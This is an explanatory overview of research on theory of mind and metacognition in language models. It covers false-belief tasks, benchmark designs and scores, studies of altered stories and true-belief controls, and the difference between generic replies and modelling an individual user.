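# Theory of mind and metacognition in language models, and the difference between a generic answer and a model of one person

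## What are theory of mind, metacognition and a model of one person?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to an agent and to use them to predict or explain what it does. For example, a person uses theory of mind when they see a colleague patting her pockets at a locked door and conclude that she thinks her keys are in one of them. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the late 1970s, and in the 2020s researchers began asking the same kinds of questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Metacognition is judging and regulating one's own knowledge and thinking, for example by saying how likely one's answer is to be right.

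People also bring chatbots their own troubles. A chatbot may give a generic answer, chosen because it suits most people who would send the same message. Or it may use an individual model, which is a representation of one person's beliefs, wants or feelings that changes the answer when that person differs from most. Both approaches can produce the same reply, so a good reply alone does not show which one the chatbot used.

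The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them helps predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a human actor struggling to get bananas that were out of reach, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks off a box before moving it.

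That score does not show how Sarah chose. Premack and Woodruff could rule out simple picture-matching, since the same objects appeared in every scene, but she might have recognised a familiar sequence and chosen the picture that completed it. Or she might have chosen what she would do herself in the actor's place, which requires some understanding of the actor's purpose but not of what the actor knows. To test this last possibility, they proposed changing the actor. If Sarah's choices vary with who is in the cage, she cannot simply be choosing what she would do herself. The same check applies to any predictor, including a chatbot. A prediction that never varies with the person may often be right without being based on anything about that person.

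### The false-belief task

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts a deeper problem that several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, raised when commenting on the chimpanzee work. An observer can often predict behaviour from the state of the world alone. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is searching for it, an observer with no notion of belief can still reasonably predict that she will look in the basket. Considering her belief about where the chocolate is would change the prediction only if that belief were false.

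Wimmer and Perner built a test on this reasoning in 1983, and two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it into the Sally-Anne task, now the standard version. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the chocolate. Four-year-olds tend to get this right, while younger children tend to say the box, where the chocolate actually is. A test of this form is called a false-belief task because the correct answer depends on a character's outdated belief, not on the true state of the world.

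Failing the Sally-Anne test doesn't necessarily show that a child can't reason about beliefs. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, work out that Sally could not have seen the move, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she should. A control that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, keeps most of these demands but doesn't involve beliefs. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this too, so they may have trouble setting aside the present state of things, whether or not a belief is involved.

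Bloom and German consider success more informative than failure, so a two-year-old who passed would be an important finding. Passing is weaker evidence for language models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that versions of the classic stories were probably in the training text, so a model may have memorised the wording.

The philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested varying what the subject knows about the other party's evidence and checking whether her predictions change accordingly. For example, she could see the key turned while he is not looking, and then while he is. Bennett also warned that actions reveal beliefs only if we assume something about wants, and reveal wants only if we assume something about beliefs. Sally's walk to the basket shows where she thinks the chocolate is only if she wants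 the chocolate. Similarly, a learner driver who never asks about the examiner's report may not care about it, or may not know it exists.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket" is a first-order attribution, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket" is second-order. Papers number these differently. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) counts the reasoner's own mental state as the first order, so its sixth-order questions are fifth-order under the numbering used here. It puts the usual adult limit at five, which is four under the numbering used here. Premack and Woodruff had similarly guessed that about four steps of embedding make people uncomfortable. But a question with four nested "thinks" may need no nested reasoning. In an example from *Beyond Belief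 Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), everybody watched the cake move and knows that the others watched, so the answer is simply where the cake is.

### Metacognition

Premack and Woodruff's definition covered mental states attributed to oneself as well as to others, and one variant of the false-belief task tests whether children can attribute a past false belief to themselves. An experimenter shows a child a sweet tube and asks what is inside. The child says sweets. The experimenter then opens the tube to reveal a pencil and asks what the child had thought was in it. Bloom and German report that younger children typically do not acknowledge their earlier mistake. Metacognition extends this self-attribution from past beliefs to present knowledge. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines it as the capacity to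 monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), adds control, which means acting on that evaluation by planning, switching strategy or putting in more effort. Liu and colleagues also found no agreed definition for language models. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model revises its own output, a much looser sense than the one psychologists use.

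Much of the work on monitoring uses stated confidence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination, which many papers call sensitivity, is giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

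A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose it answers a hundred questions, gets seventy right, and states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination because it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. If it instead states 95% confidence for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one, it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every answer it gave at 90% is wrong.

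The flat 70% is a generic answer about oneself because it fits questions only on average. Self-knowledge can also be generic in another way, since a model might know what language models in general can do but little about its own abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) concluded from twenty models that their self-knowledge is generic in this second way.

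### How a language model is trained

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, as Keller and Eisenmann describe it, the model processes enormous amounts of text, largely from the internet, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. They use examples of instructions and good responses so that the model answers a request when it might otherwise just continue the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank the model's responses, and training moves the model towards the kind they rate highly. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate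 reasoning before they answer.

None of this ordinarily involves the particular person who will type a message next year. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) contrasts RLHF, which generalises feedback from thousands of people, with a model's inferences from the current conversation, which can be personal to the user. The model can base such inferences on the user's message and on personal context, which is information about the user, such as a profile or memories of past conversations, that the software adds to the model's input at the moment of use. Personal context doesn't change the model's parameters, so without it the model answers the same user as it would a stranger. Over-personalisation is the use of personal information where it makes the answer worse, narrower or unwelcome, as when a chatbot brings up a user's failed driving tests after she asks for the quickest way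 to the airport.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple first training goal doesn't imply simple abilities. They disagree with critics who conclude from the simplicity of that goal that models only reproduce patterns from their training text and understand nothing. The tests measure whether a model's outputs track what somebody believes, wants or knows, which is a separate question from whether the model really has a mind. Street and colleagues compare models' scores with those of adults without assuming that the same processes produce both. Liu and colleagues say that metacognition doesn't necessarily require consciousness. Street cites Dennett's "intentional stance", on which describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is justified to the extent that the description helps to explain and predict its behaviour. In that sense, "The model inferred that she was upset" can be a useful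 description without settling whether the model has a mind.

### One hundred people and a driving test

Suppose a hundred people tell a chatbot, "I failed my driving test for the third time." Seventy want practical tips for the next attempt, and thirty want comfort. A chatbot that always gives tips would suit seventy people without having modelled any of them.

The chatbot's correct answers come from knowing what people in general are like, which psychologists call normative accuracy. Distinctive accuracy is accuracy about how a person differs from people in general, and the chatbot has none here because it treats the thirty exactly like the seventy. "Tips for everyone" is the population baseline, the prediction made with no information about the individual. A personal prediction is evidence of knowledge about the person only if it beats seventy, and the baseline is often surprisingly hard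 to beat.

A group falls between people in general and a single person. Suppose forty of the hundred people are teenagers, and twenty-two of those teenagers want comfort, compared with only eight of the sixty adults. A chatbot that comforts teenagers and gives adults tips suits twenty-two teenagers and fifty-two adults, or seventy-four people in all. It improves on the baseline by using each person's age, but it still gives all forty teenagers the same reply, including the eighteen who wanted tips.

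To do better, the chatbot needs information about the person. One of those eighteen may have mentioned, two messages earlier, that her next test is on Friday and that she keeps stalling on hills. Suppose the chatbot gives her tips for that reason, but would have comforted her if she had written that she could not face another test. Its answer then depends on something that sets her apart from other teenagers. The line between group and person is not sharp, because "teenagers with a test on Friday who stall on hills" is also a group, though a very small one, and a model may well use what such people usually want to interpret what she wrote. The practical question is how much the answer changes when one person's details change, and whether it changes in the right direction.

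It also matters whether the model is supposed to capture her mental states, her traits or her preferences. A mental state is what she feels or thinks now, such as being upset this evening or believing that the examiner was unfair. Sally's belief about the chocolate is a mental state that lasts until she looks in the basket. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as a tendency to worry. A preference is what she would choose between options, such as blunt advice over gentle. Someone who nearly always prefers blunt advice may be in tears tonight and not want it, and a profile that has correctly recorded her preference will then produce the wrong reply. An experiment showing that a model can predict which of two answers a user will pick does not show that it can tell when she is upset.

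Wants can also conflict over time. Street's example is a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that don't challenge the voter's own political biases. A model that is good at predicting which answers will please the voter may satisfy that preference while hindering the choice of the best candidate. The learner driver might give a consoling reply top marks this evening, even though she wants above all to pass Friday's test. A rating collected as she reads would reflect her liking for the reply rather than her wish to pass. Long-run feedback is a judgement of an answer made after its consequences are known or simulated. For her, that would mean being asked to rate the reply again after the test.

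## How are language models tested for theory of mind, and how do they score?

In most tests of theory of mind, a language model reads a short story or conversation about invented characters rather than the user, and answers a question about what one of them believes, wants or feels. These questions are easy to score because the text settles the answer. There is no such text for checking what a real user wants to hear, such as a learner driver who has just failed her test.

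### The main types of test

In the Sally-Anne task, the character is wrong about where an object is, while in another common false-belief task, the character is wrong about what a container holds. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the word "chocolate" on its label. She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. The model has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag, and the correct answer is chocolate. These tests usually offer two answers, one that fits the character's belief and one that fits the facts.

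Higher-order tests add beliefs about beliefs. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A second-order question is where Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is. The answer is the box, because Bob does not know that Alice moved the ball. Hi-ToM, a widely used test from 2023, goes up to the fourth order.

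Faux pas tests use stories in which someone hurts another person's feelings by accident. For example, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, without knowing that the friend has just bought them. The model has to identify the awkward remark and, in some versions, say whether the speaker knew the curtains were new. In an irony item, a man might say "lovely day for a picnic" as the rain starts, and the model has to recognise that he means the opposite.

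The psychologist Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories in 1994. Their characters say things that are not literally true, such as lies, white lies, jokes and double bluffs, and the person taking the test explains why. Raters mark the written explanations, so there are no answer options to guess from. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turned the stories into multiple-choice questions. In one question, Li Xiao and Wang Qiang's team wins an academic competition, and Wang Qiang also wins the award for best paper. Li Xiao tells him how happy she is that he won the award, but that evening she tells her father that she is sad. The correct option is that she is happy about her friend's award and sad that she did not win one herself. One wrong option is that she is happy about the team's win, as many people in her place would be, but the happiness she described to Wang Qiang was about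 his award.

FANToM, also from 2023, uses conversations in which speakers know different things because some of them leave and come back. Suppose David leaves a group chat, Linda tells the others what breed her dog is, and David returns. A fact question would be "What breed is Linda's dog?" A belief question would be "What breed does David think Linda's dog is?", and the correct answer is that he does not know. These conversations are much longer than the classic stories. In the samples of older tests used in *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025), FANToM conversations average 636 English words, and false-belief stories from ToMi, a 2019 test, average 51.

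*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a test that changes one fact of a story at a time. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees this happen in one version but not in the other. The model then chooses whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk.

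A model that always chose "oat milk" would be right whenever Noor misses the swap and wrong whenever she sees it. Gandhi and colleagues therefore give credit for the false-belief version only if the model also passes the true-belief version. The template also allows harder questions, in which the model must predict what Noor will do, or infer what she believes after reading that she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher. The full test has 200 stories with 25 versions each, for a total of 5,000 items.

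### Chance levels and human comparisons

A raw score means little without the score that guessing would produce. A guess is right half the time with two options, a quarter of the time with the four in CogToM, and about 7% of the time with the fifteen in Hi-ToM. The guessing score also depends on the scoring rule. A model that guesses on BigToM gets half of the single questions right, but gets both versions of a story right only a quarter of the time.

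"Human level" also has several meanings. Some researchers compare models with published results for children, while others give the same questions to newly recruited adults. Tong and colleagues instead had pairs of graduate students in philosophy and AI answer the questions independently, and reported how often the two agreed. High agreement shows that people find a question clear, but it is not a human test score.

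Even when people and models get the same questions, the conditions can differ. Gandhi and colleagues gave their human participants instructions and a worked example, so they consider it fairer to compare people with models that have also received an example. A model can also have an advantage because the whole story is in its input while it answers, whereas participants in a small human pilot by You and colleagues could not reread the stories.

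### Early results

The psychologist Michal Kosinski produced some of the first widely discussed results. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for his study, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task came with three control stories in which the character's belief was true, and with reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass, so it would almost never pass by guessing. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed 75%, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

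In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on several types of test. GPT-4 matched people on false belief and beat them on irony, but it did worse on faux pas. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, got a nearly perfect score on faux pas, better than people did. It scored so well because the correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker had not known, and follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to give that answer about speakers in general. GPT-4's low score seemed to come from not committing to either answer.

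Many of the items that Strachan and colleagues used came from published work, so GPT-4's training data may have included them. ToMBench, a 2024 test, avoided this problem with newly written questions, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on it.

On BigToM, GPT-4 did very well when the question followed the order of events. Without a worked example, it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right for 97% of stories when inferring a belief from what the character saw, and for 79% when predicting what the character would do. It did much worse at inferring a belief from an action, getting both versions right for only 40% of stories. It got 86% of the true-belief versions and 53% of the false-belief versions right, compared with 82% and 72% for people. People may find these questions hard because the story leaves open whether the character noticed the change. Noor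 might have used the pitcher without knowing about the swap, or she might have known and not cared.

Street and colleagues wrote a higher-order test by hand and gave it to five models and a new sample of adults. GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, reached or nearly reached the adult level overall. GPT-4 did better than the adults on the fifth-order questions, which are the deepest in the test and the hardest for people.

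### Overall scores in 2026

CogToM is the broadest of the recent tests. It has 8,513 questions based on 46 tasks, most of them from psychology. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. They asked each question five times with the options in different orders, so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one answer letter. The Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%.

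GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the stories, which people then checked and corrected. This might give it an advantage, although Gandhi and colleagues found little sign of one when they tested GPT-4 on BigToM, whose stories GPT-4 had written. They had Claude 2 write a second set, and GPT-4 scored similarly on both. GPT-4 also did better than Claude 2 on the stories Claude 2 wrote.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on selected questions from nine older tests. The models had to choose an option without writing anything else. The table gives the results on five of the tests for two models from 2026 and one from 2023. The 2026 models are not their developers' strongest.

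| Test | Options | Chance | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 2 | 50% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| FANToM | 2 | 50% | 77.6% | 72.2% | 61.8% |
| ToMi | 2 | 50% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 59.1% |
| CogToM | 4 | 25% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| Hi-ToM | 15 | 7% | 55.8% | 64.9% | 41.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored 64.9% on Hi-ToM and 70.9% on ToMi, but it did better on Hi-ToM relative to chance. It covered 62% of the distance between chance and a perfect score on Hi-ToM, compared with 42% on ToMi.

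GPT-3.5 does about as well as models released more than two years later. Averaged over all nine tests, it scored 71.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 70.9%. GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the older questions in training, but that cannot fully explain the result, because it also scores close to the newer models on CogToM, which came out more than two years after GPT-3.5. These tests therefore barely distinguish old models from newer small ones when the models have to answer immediately.

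The better models now do about as well as people on the Strange Stories too. Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, gave an adapted version to five models and a human control group, varying how many useful clues and how much distracting information each story contained. Older and smaller models did worse when there were fewer clues, and distractions sometimes misled them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, roughly matched the human group even in the hardest conditions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B answered every Strange Stories question correctly, but this result is less convincing because the same two models marked the answers.

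### Who believes what

A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about other beliefs in the same story. To check for this, Bawatneh and colleagues had models list everything each character believes in 895 stories from ToMBench. They compared these lists with reference lists using F1, a score that is high only if most of the listed beliefs are correct and few are missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80.67% of the ordinary questions about the stories right, but its F1 score was 61.63 out of 100. In some cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing about an event.

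The gap between 80.67% and 61.63 doesn't measure hidden errors, because a list can lose points for omitting a belief that the reference includes, even if the model would have answered a question about that belief correctly. The reference lists also came from a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose lists scored only 72.88 when compared with human ones. When the researchers replaced the model that judged whether two beliefs matched, scores rose by 14 to 19 points.

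The pattern of errors is better evidence. Models were better at listing the events in a story than at listing what each character believes about them. In a separate task, the researchers supplied the beliefs and asked whether each piece of information was private, shared or public. Models picked the right one of the three labels only 56% to 75% of the time. Skill at listing beliefs also varied separately from skill at answering the ordinary questions. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models on the ordinary questions.

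### Higher-order questions for the newest models

Street and colleagues' result suggested that models were already good at deeply nested beliefs. You and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion with models from 2026. They found that many older questions had a shortcut like the one in their cake example, with one event settling several levels at once. Of the 120 fourth-order questions they checked in Hi-ToM, only three depended on a different event for each level. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer matched either the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer levels.

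They therefore wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event, and required the models to write the answer instead of choosing from a list. When the models answered directly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of first-order questions right but only 32.5% of fourth-order ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat. With it, GPT-6 Sol got 42% of the fourth-order questions right in the narrative-based half of the test.

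Participants in the human pilot got only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right, so these scores do not show that models do worse than people. However, the pilot used just three stories and did not allow rereading. The results do cast doubt on earlier claims based on the number of nested "thinks" in a question. You and colleagues did not examine the test by Street and colleagues, so it is unclear how many of its deepest questions have the same shortcut. Another reason for caution about counting levels is that most models Chan and colleagues tested on FANToM conversations did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

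### The same questions in other languages

Chan and colleagues had people correct translations of three existing tests, which gave them 15,115 questions across English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. All the models they compared did well on fact questions about the FANToM conversations in every language, so they could follow the text. Nearly all of them scored lower and less consistently on belief questions. DeepSeek R1, the best model, got 84.3% right in Chinese and 75.5% in English. GPT-4o scored 11 percentage points higher in Japanese than in Chinese, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8% in English and 42.1% in Japanese.

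If a model worked out David's belief from who was in the conversation, translating the conversation should make little difference as long as the model still understood it. The uneven scores suggest that at least some answers depend on the wording. On CogToM, though, most models did about equally well in Chinese and English, possibly because its stories are much shorter.

### Games against an opponent

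Story-based tests only require a model to describe a mind. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play games in which it helps to predict an opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A computer program played the employer and adapted to what the player was likely to expect.

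GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned less, with an average payoff of 18.5, but this rose to 27.8, also about what people earned, when the researchers made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. The model could therefore play considerably better than it ordinarily did. Higher earnings did not always come from better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more under this instruction, although its predictions were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two choices.

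The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than people. This game comes closer than most story tests to requiring a model of an individual, because a strategy that beats one opponent can lose to another. But the opponents followed fixed rules, and each could be observed for forty rounds. A user who writes one message to a chatbot gives it far less to learn from, and she may not behave consistently.

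### Strong and weak abilities, and what an average hides

Models are closest to people on questions about emotions and non-literal language. In CogToM, most scores in these areas are between 80% and 95%. Scores on beliefs and knowledge vary much more from model to model. Models also score about 15 percentage points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. Part of that drop may come from the questions themselves, since the two annotators agreed on only 72% of the answers in one set of second-order stories.

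Models scored poorly on questions about what another person can see, even though the annotators agreed on more than nine in ten of the answers they checked. One of these tasks describes an object with different pictures on its sides, and the model has to say which picture someone in another position sees. The median score in this area was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models regularly choose a particular wrong option. However, they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and intermediate steps would probably help them work out how a scene looks from another viewpoint.

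Models find some skills that children learn early harder than ones children learn later. GPT-5.1 got 96% on recognising emotions that a character is hiding, which children learn relatively late. It got only 62% on the See-Know task, which young children can usually do and which requires recognising that characters know about something only if they perceived it. Tong and colleagues think that models learn about minds from patterns in language, without the visual experience that children start from.

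*SocialReasonBench* (2026) uses videos to test social reasoning. People scored about 85% to 93% on every type of question. Models were generally better at recognising intentions and feelings than at explaining what caused a social situation or how it might have turned out differently, and this gap was statistically significant for six of the eight models.

An average over all these abilities depends heavily on which questions it includes. The best overall score in the comparison by Chung and colleagues was 73.2%, from Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. GPT-3.5 was slightly behind. Some of the tests include control questions, which check things such as whether the model has followed the story. Without those questions, Jev's score fell to 69.1%, below GPT-3.5's 70.9%.

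Even an average for a single ability can hide an important difference between tasks. CogToM's score for understanding desires includes questions about someone who still wants to carry out an interrupted plan, on which the 22 models averaged about 95%. It also includes a written version of the yummy-yucky task, on which they averaged only about 60% and Llama 2 7B scored below 20%, although the annotators agreed on every answer. The task comes from an experiment with toddlers, who mostly preferred crackers to broccoli. The experimenter showed that she preferred broccoli, then asked for some food, so a child had to set aside its own taste to give her what she wanted. Of the two tasks, only the yummy-yucky task requires a model to recognise that one person likes something that others do not.

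## Do correct answers show that a model tracks beliefs?

A model that says Sally will look in the basket may have worked out what she believes, but it could also, for example, remember similar stories. It could remember them word for word or as a template in which somebody leaves, something moves, and the answer is the old location. A model that relies on this template would probably do well on anything resembling the Sally-Anne task. But if Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the chocolate, the model would probably still say the basket, which is now wrong.

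Another possibility is that the model tracks what has changed, using a general way of telling outdated records from current ones. Sally's belief is a record of where the chocolate used to be, and so is a photograph taken before Anne moved it. If the model works this way, it should succeed on unfamiliar stories, and the same internal parts should handle beliefs and photographs. It should also make mistakes when there are many changes to follow, even if the question is only about facts.

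Or the language model may have a causal model of minds, in which what people see gives them beliefs, and beliefs combine with wants and the drawbacks of acting to produce actions. If so, it should be able to predict actions from beliefs and wants, and infer beliefs and wants from actions, without contradicting itself. Its predictions should also stay the same when a story about fruit becomes a story about films with the same structure.

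More than one of these explanations can be true. A causal model of minds needs some way to separate outdated information from current information. A language model could also use a template for familiar stories and a better method for the rest.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories that Kosinski had given to GPT-3.5 and changed details that should change the answer. One story was about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original version, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag. The probability was still 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when she believed a friend who had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

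In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Ullman had both men return and asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. A template would produce this error because it always gives the old location, whoever the question is about.

The answers also varied with the wording. When Ullman wrote that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn. In an earlier draft he had reported that it favoured chocolate, apparently because he had typed an extra space in the story.

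Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but cannot work out 213 × 261. It scores over 99%, but it has probably memorised answers without learning how to multiply.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's changes into a larger test and gave it to several models, including GPT-4. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the original stories about moved objects, but none when the containers were transparent or when the object was on a container rather than in it. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes. GPT-4 was better than the older model at the standard stories but worse at some of the altered ones, as one would expect if it had learned the template more thoroughly. The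 percentages are rough because there were only 73 examples of moved objects in total.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the template comes from what people choose to write about. A story in which a man comes home, sees his cat in a glass box and knows where it is would be dull, so few such stories appear in the training text. Training a model to be helpful may add to the problem by making it treat every detail, such as a misleading label, as important.

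### Stories chosen because a model fails them

Researchers can write only so many altered stories by hand, and later models may see them in training. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult stories automatically. It builds each story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After every action, it updates a record of the world and of what each character knows, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model. Some stories include a character who watches in secret, or one who is in the room but too distracted to notice what happens. The program adds a few actions at a time, questions the model it is testing, and favours the versions on which the model does worst.

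In the best-known result, GPT-4o scored 9% on the hardest of 18 sets of stories, in which characters move objects between containers and between rooms. It scored between 16% and 77% on the other sets, and got 61% right on a random sample of belief questions about the stories chosen to defeat it. GPT-4o therefore nearly always fails on some stories, but the 9% doesn't measure how often it would fail on an ordinary one. The answer key is reliable, since a human check of 100 questions agreed with it on 99.

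For about half of the questions, every character would give the same answer because they all have the same information. A model can answer these questions by tracking events, without separately tracking anyone's beliefs. GPT-4o got 37% of them right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' answers would differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models have trouble following events, which would explain many errors without any special difficulty in reasoning about minds. Answering from a template could also contribute to this pattern, because the template gives an object's old location even when everyone saw it move.

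Sclar and colleagues also used the program to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but stayed close to zero on FANToM, whose conversations are much longer than the training stories. Ullman had warned that gains like these would be hard to interpret. When a model can train on huge numbers of generated test questions, a higher score does not show whether it has learned to reason about beliefs or has just seen enough similar cases.

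### Replies to the altered tests

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites experiments by Strachan and colleagues as evidence that adults also sometimes fail on altered stories. A few failures therefore cannot show that a model lacks an ability that people have, although getting every question of one type wrong is stronger evidence.

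Some of the failures may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models go wrong. They concluded that models often miss the commonsense inference that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappear when the story spells out such implications. They point out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Such a model might be able to infer Sam's beliefs from what she sees, but fail because it does not realise that she can see what is in the bag.

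Newer models also fail less often. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, since models might have trained on the originals. They report results on seven changes for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. On five of the seven, Claude got full marks when it wrote out its reasoning and 70% when it did not.

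In one of the new stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

De Haan and colleagues think that Claude could already solve such problems and that written reasoning makes it more likely to find the solution. They doubt that this is a new kind of reasoning, mainly because an earlier study found that training models to reason mostly makes them more reliable on problems the underlying models could already solve. Their own experiment cannot confirm this, because Claude has had the same training even when written reasoning is switched off. The experiment also used only one story for each change.

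None of the models got full marks on the other two changes, which involved transparent containers and an object placed on top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes require picturing the scene, but the wording of the stories may also be part of the reason. In Ullman's version of the second change, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version says only that its character, Adu, comes in and does not know what happened while he was away, so "where he left it" is a reasonable answer to the question of where he will look.

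### True-belief controls

In nearly all of these altered stories, the character's belief is true. John can see where the cat is, and Sam knows what she put in the bag. A simpler way to detect a template is a true-belief control, which keeps the original story but lets the character see the object move. BigToM's paired stories about Noor work the same way. A model that always gives the old location scores 100% if every story involves a false belief, but 50% if half the stories are true-belief controls.

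De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier study that show how much the true-belief controls matter. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. Raising the reasoning effort of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, from low to high increased its false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. For o1, more effort raised the true-belief score from 37% to 49% and left the false-belief score almost unchanged.

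Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, studied these controls in 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 12 stories with 16 versions each. The character sees the object move in half of the versions and misses the move in the other half. The last sentence either mentions a belief, as in "John thinks the book is in the", or describes an action, as in "John goes to get the book from the". The order of the two locations also varies, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the location mentioned last. The researchers counted the location to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer.

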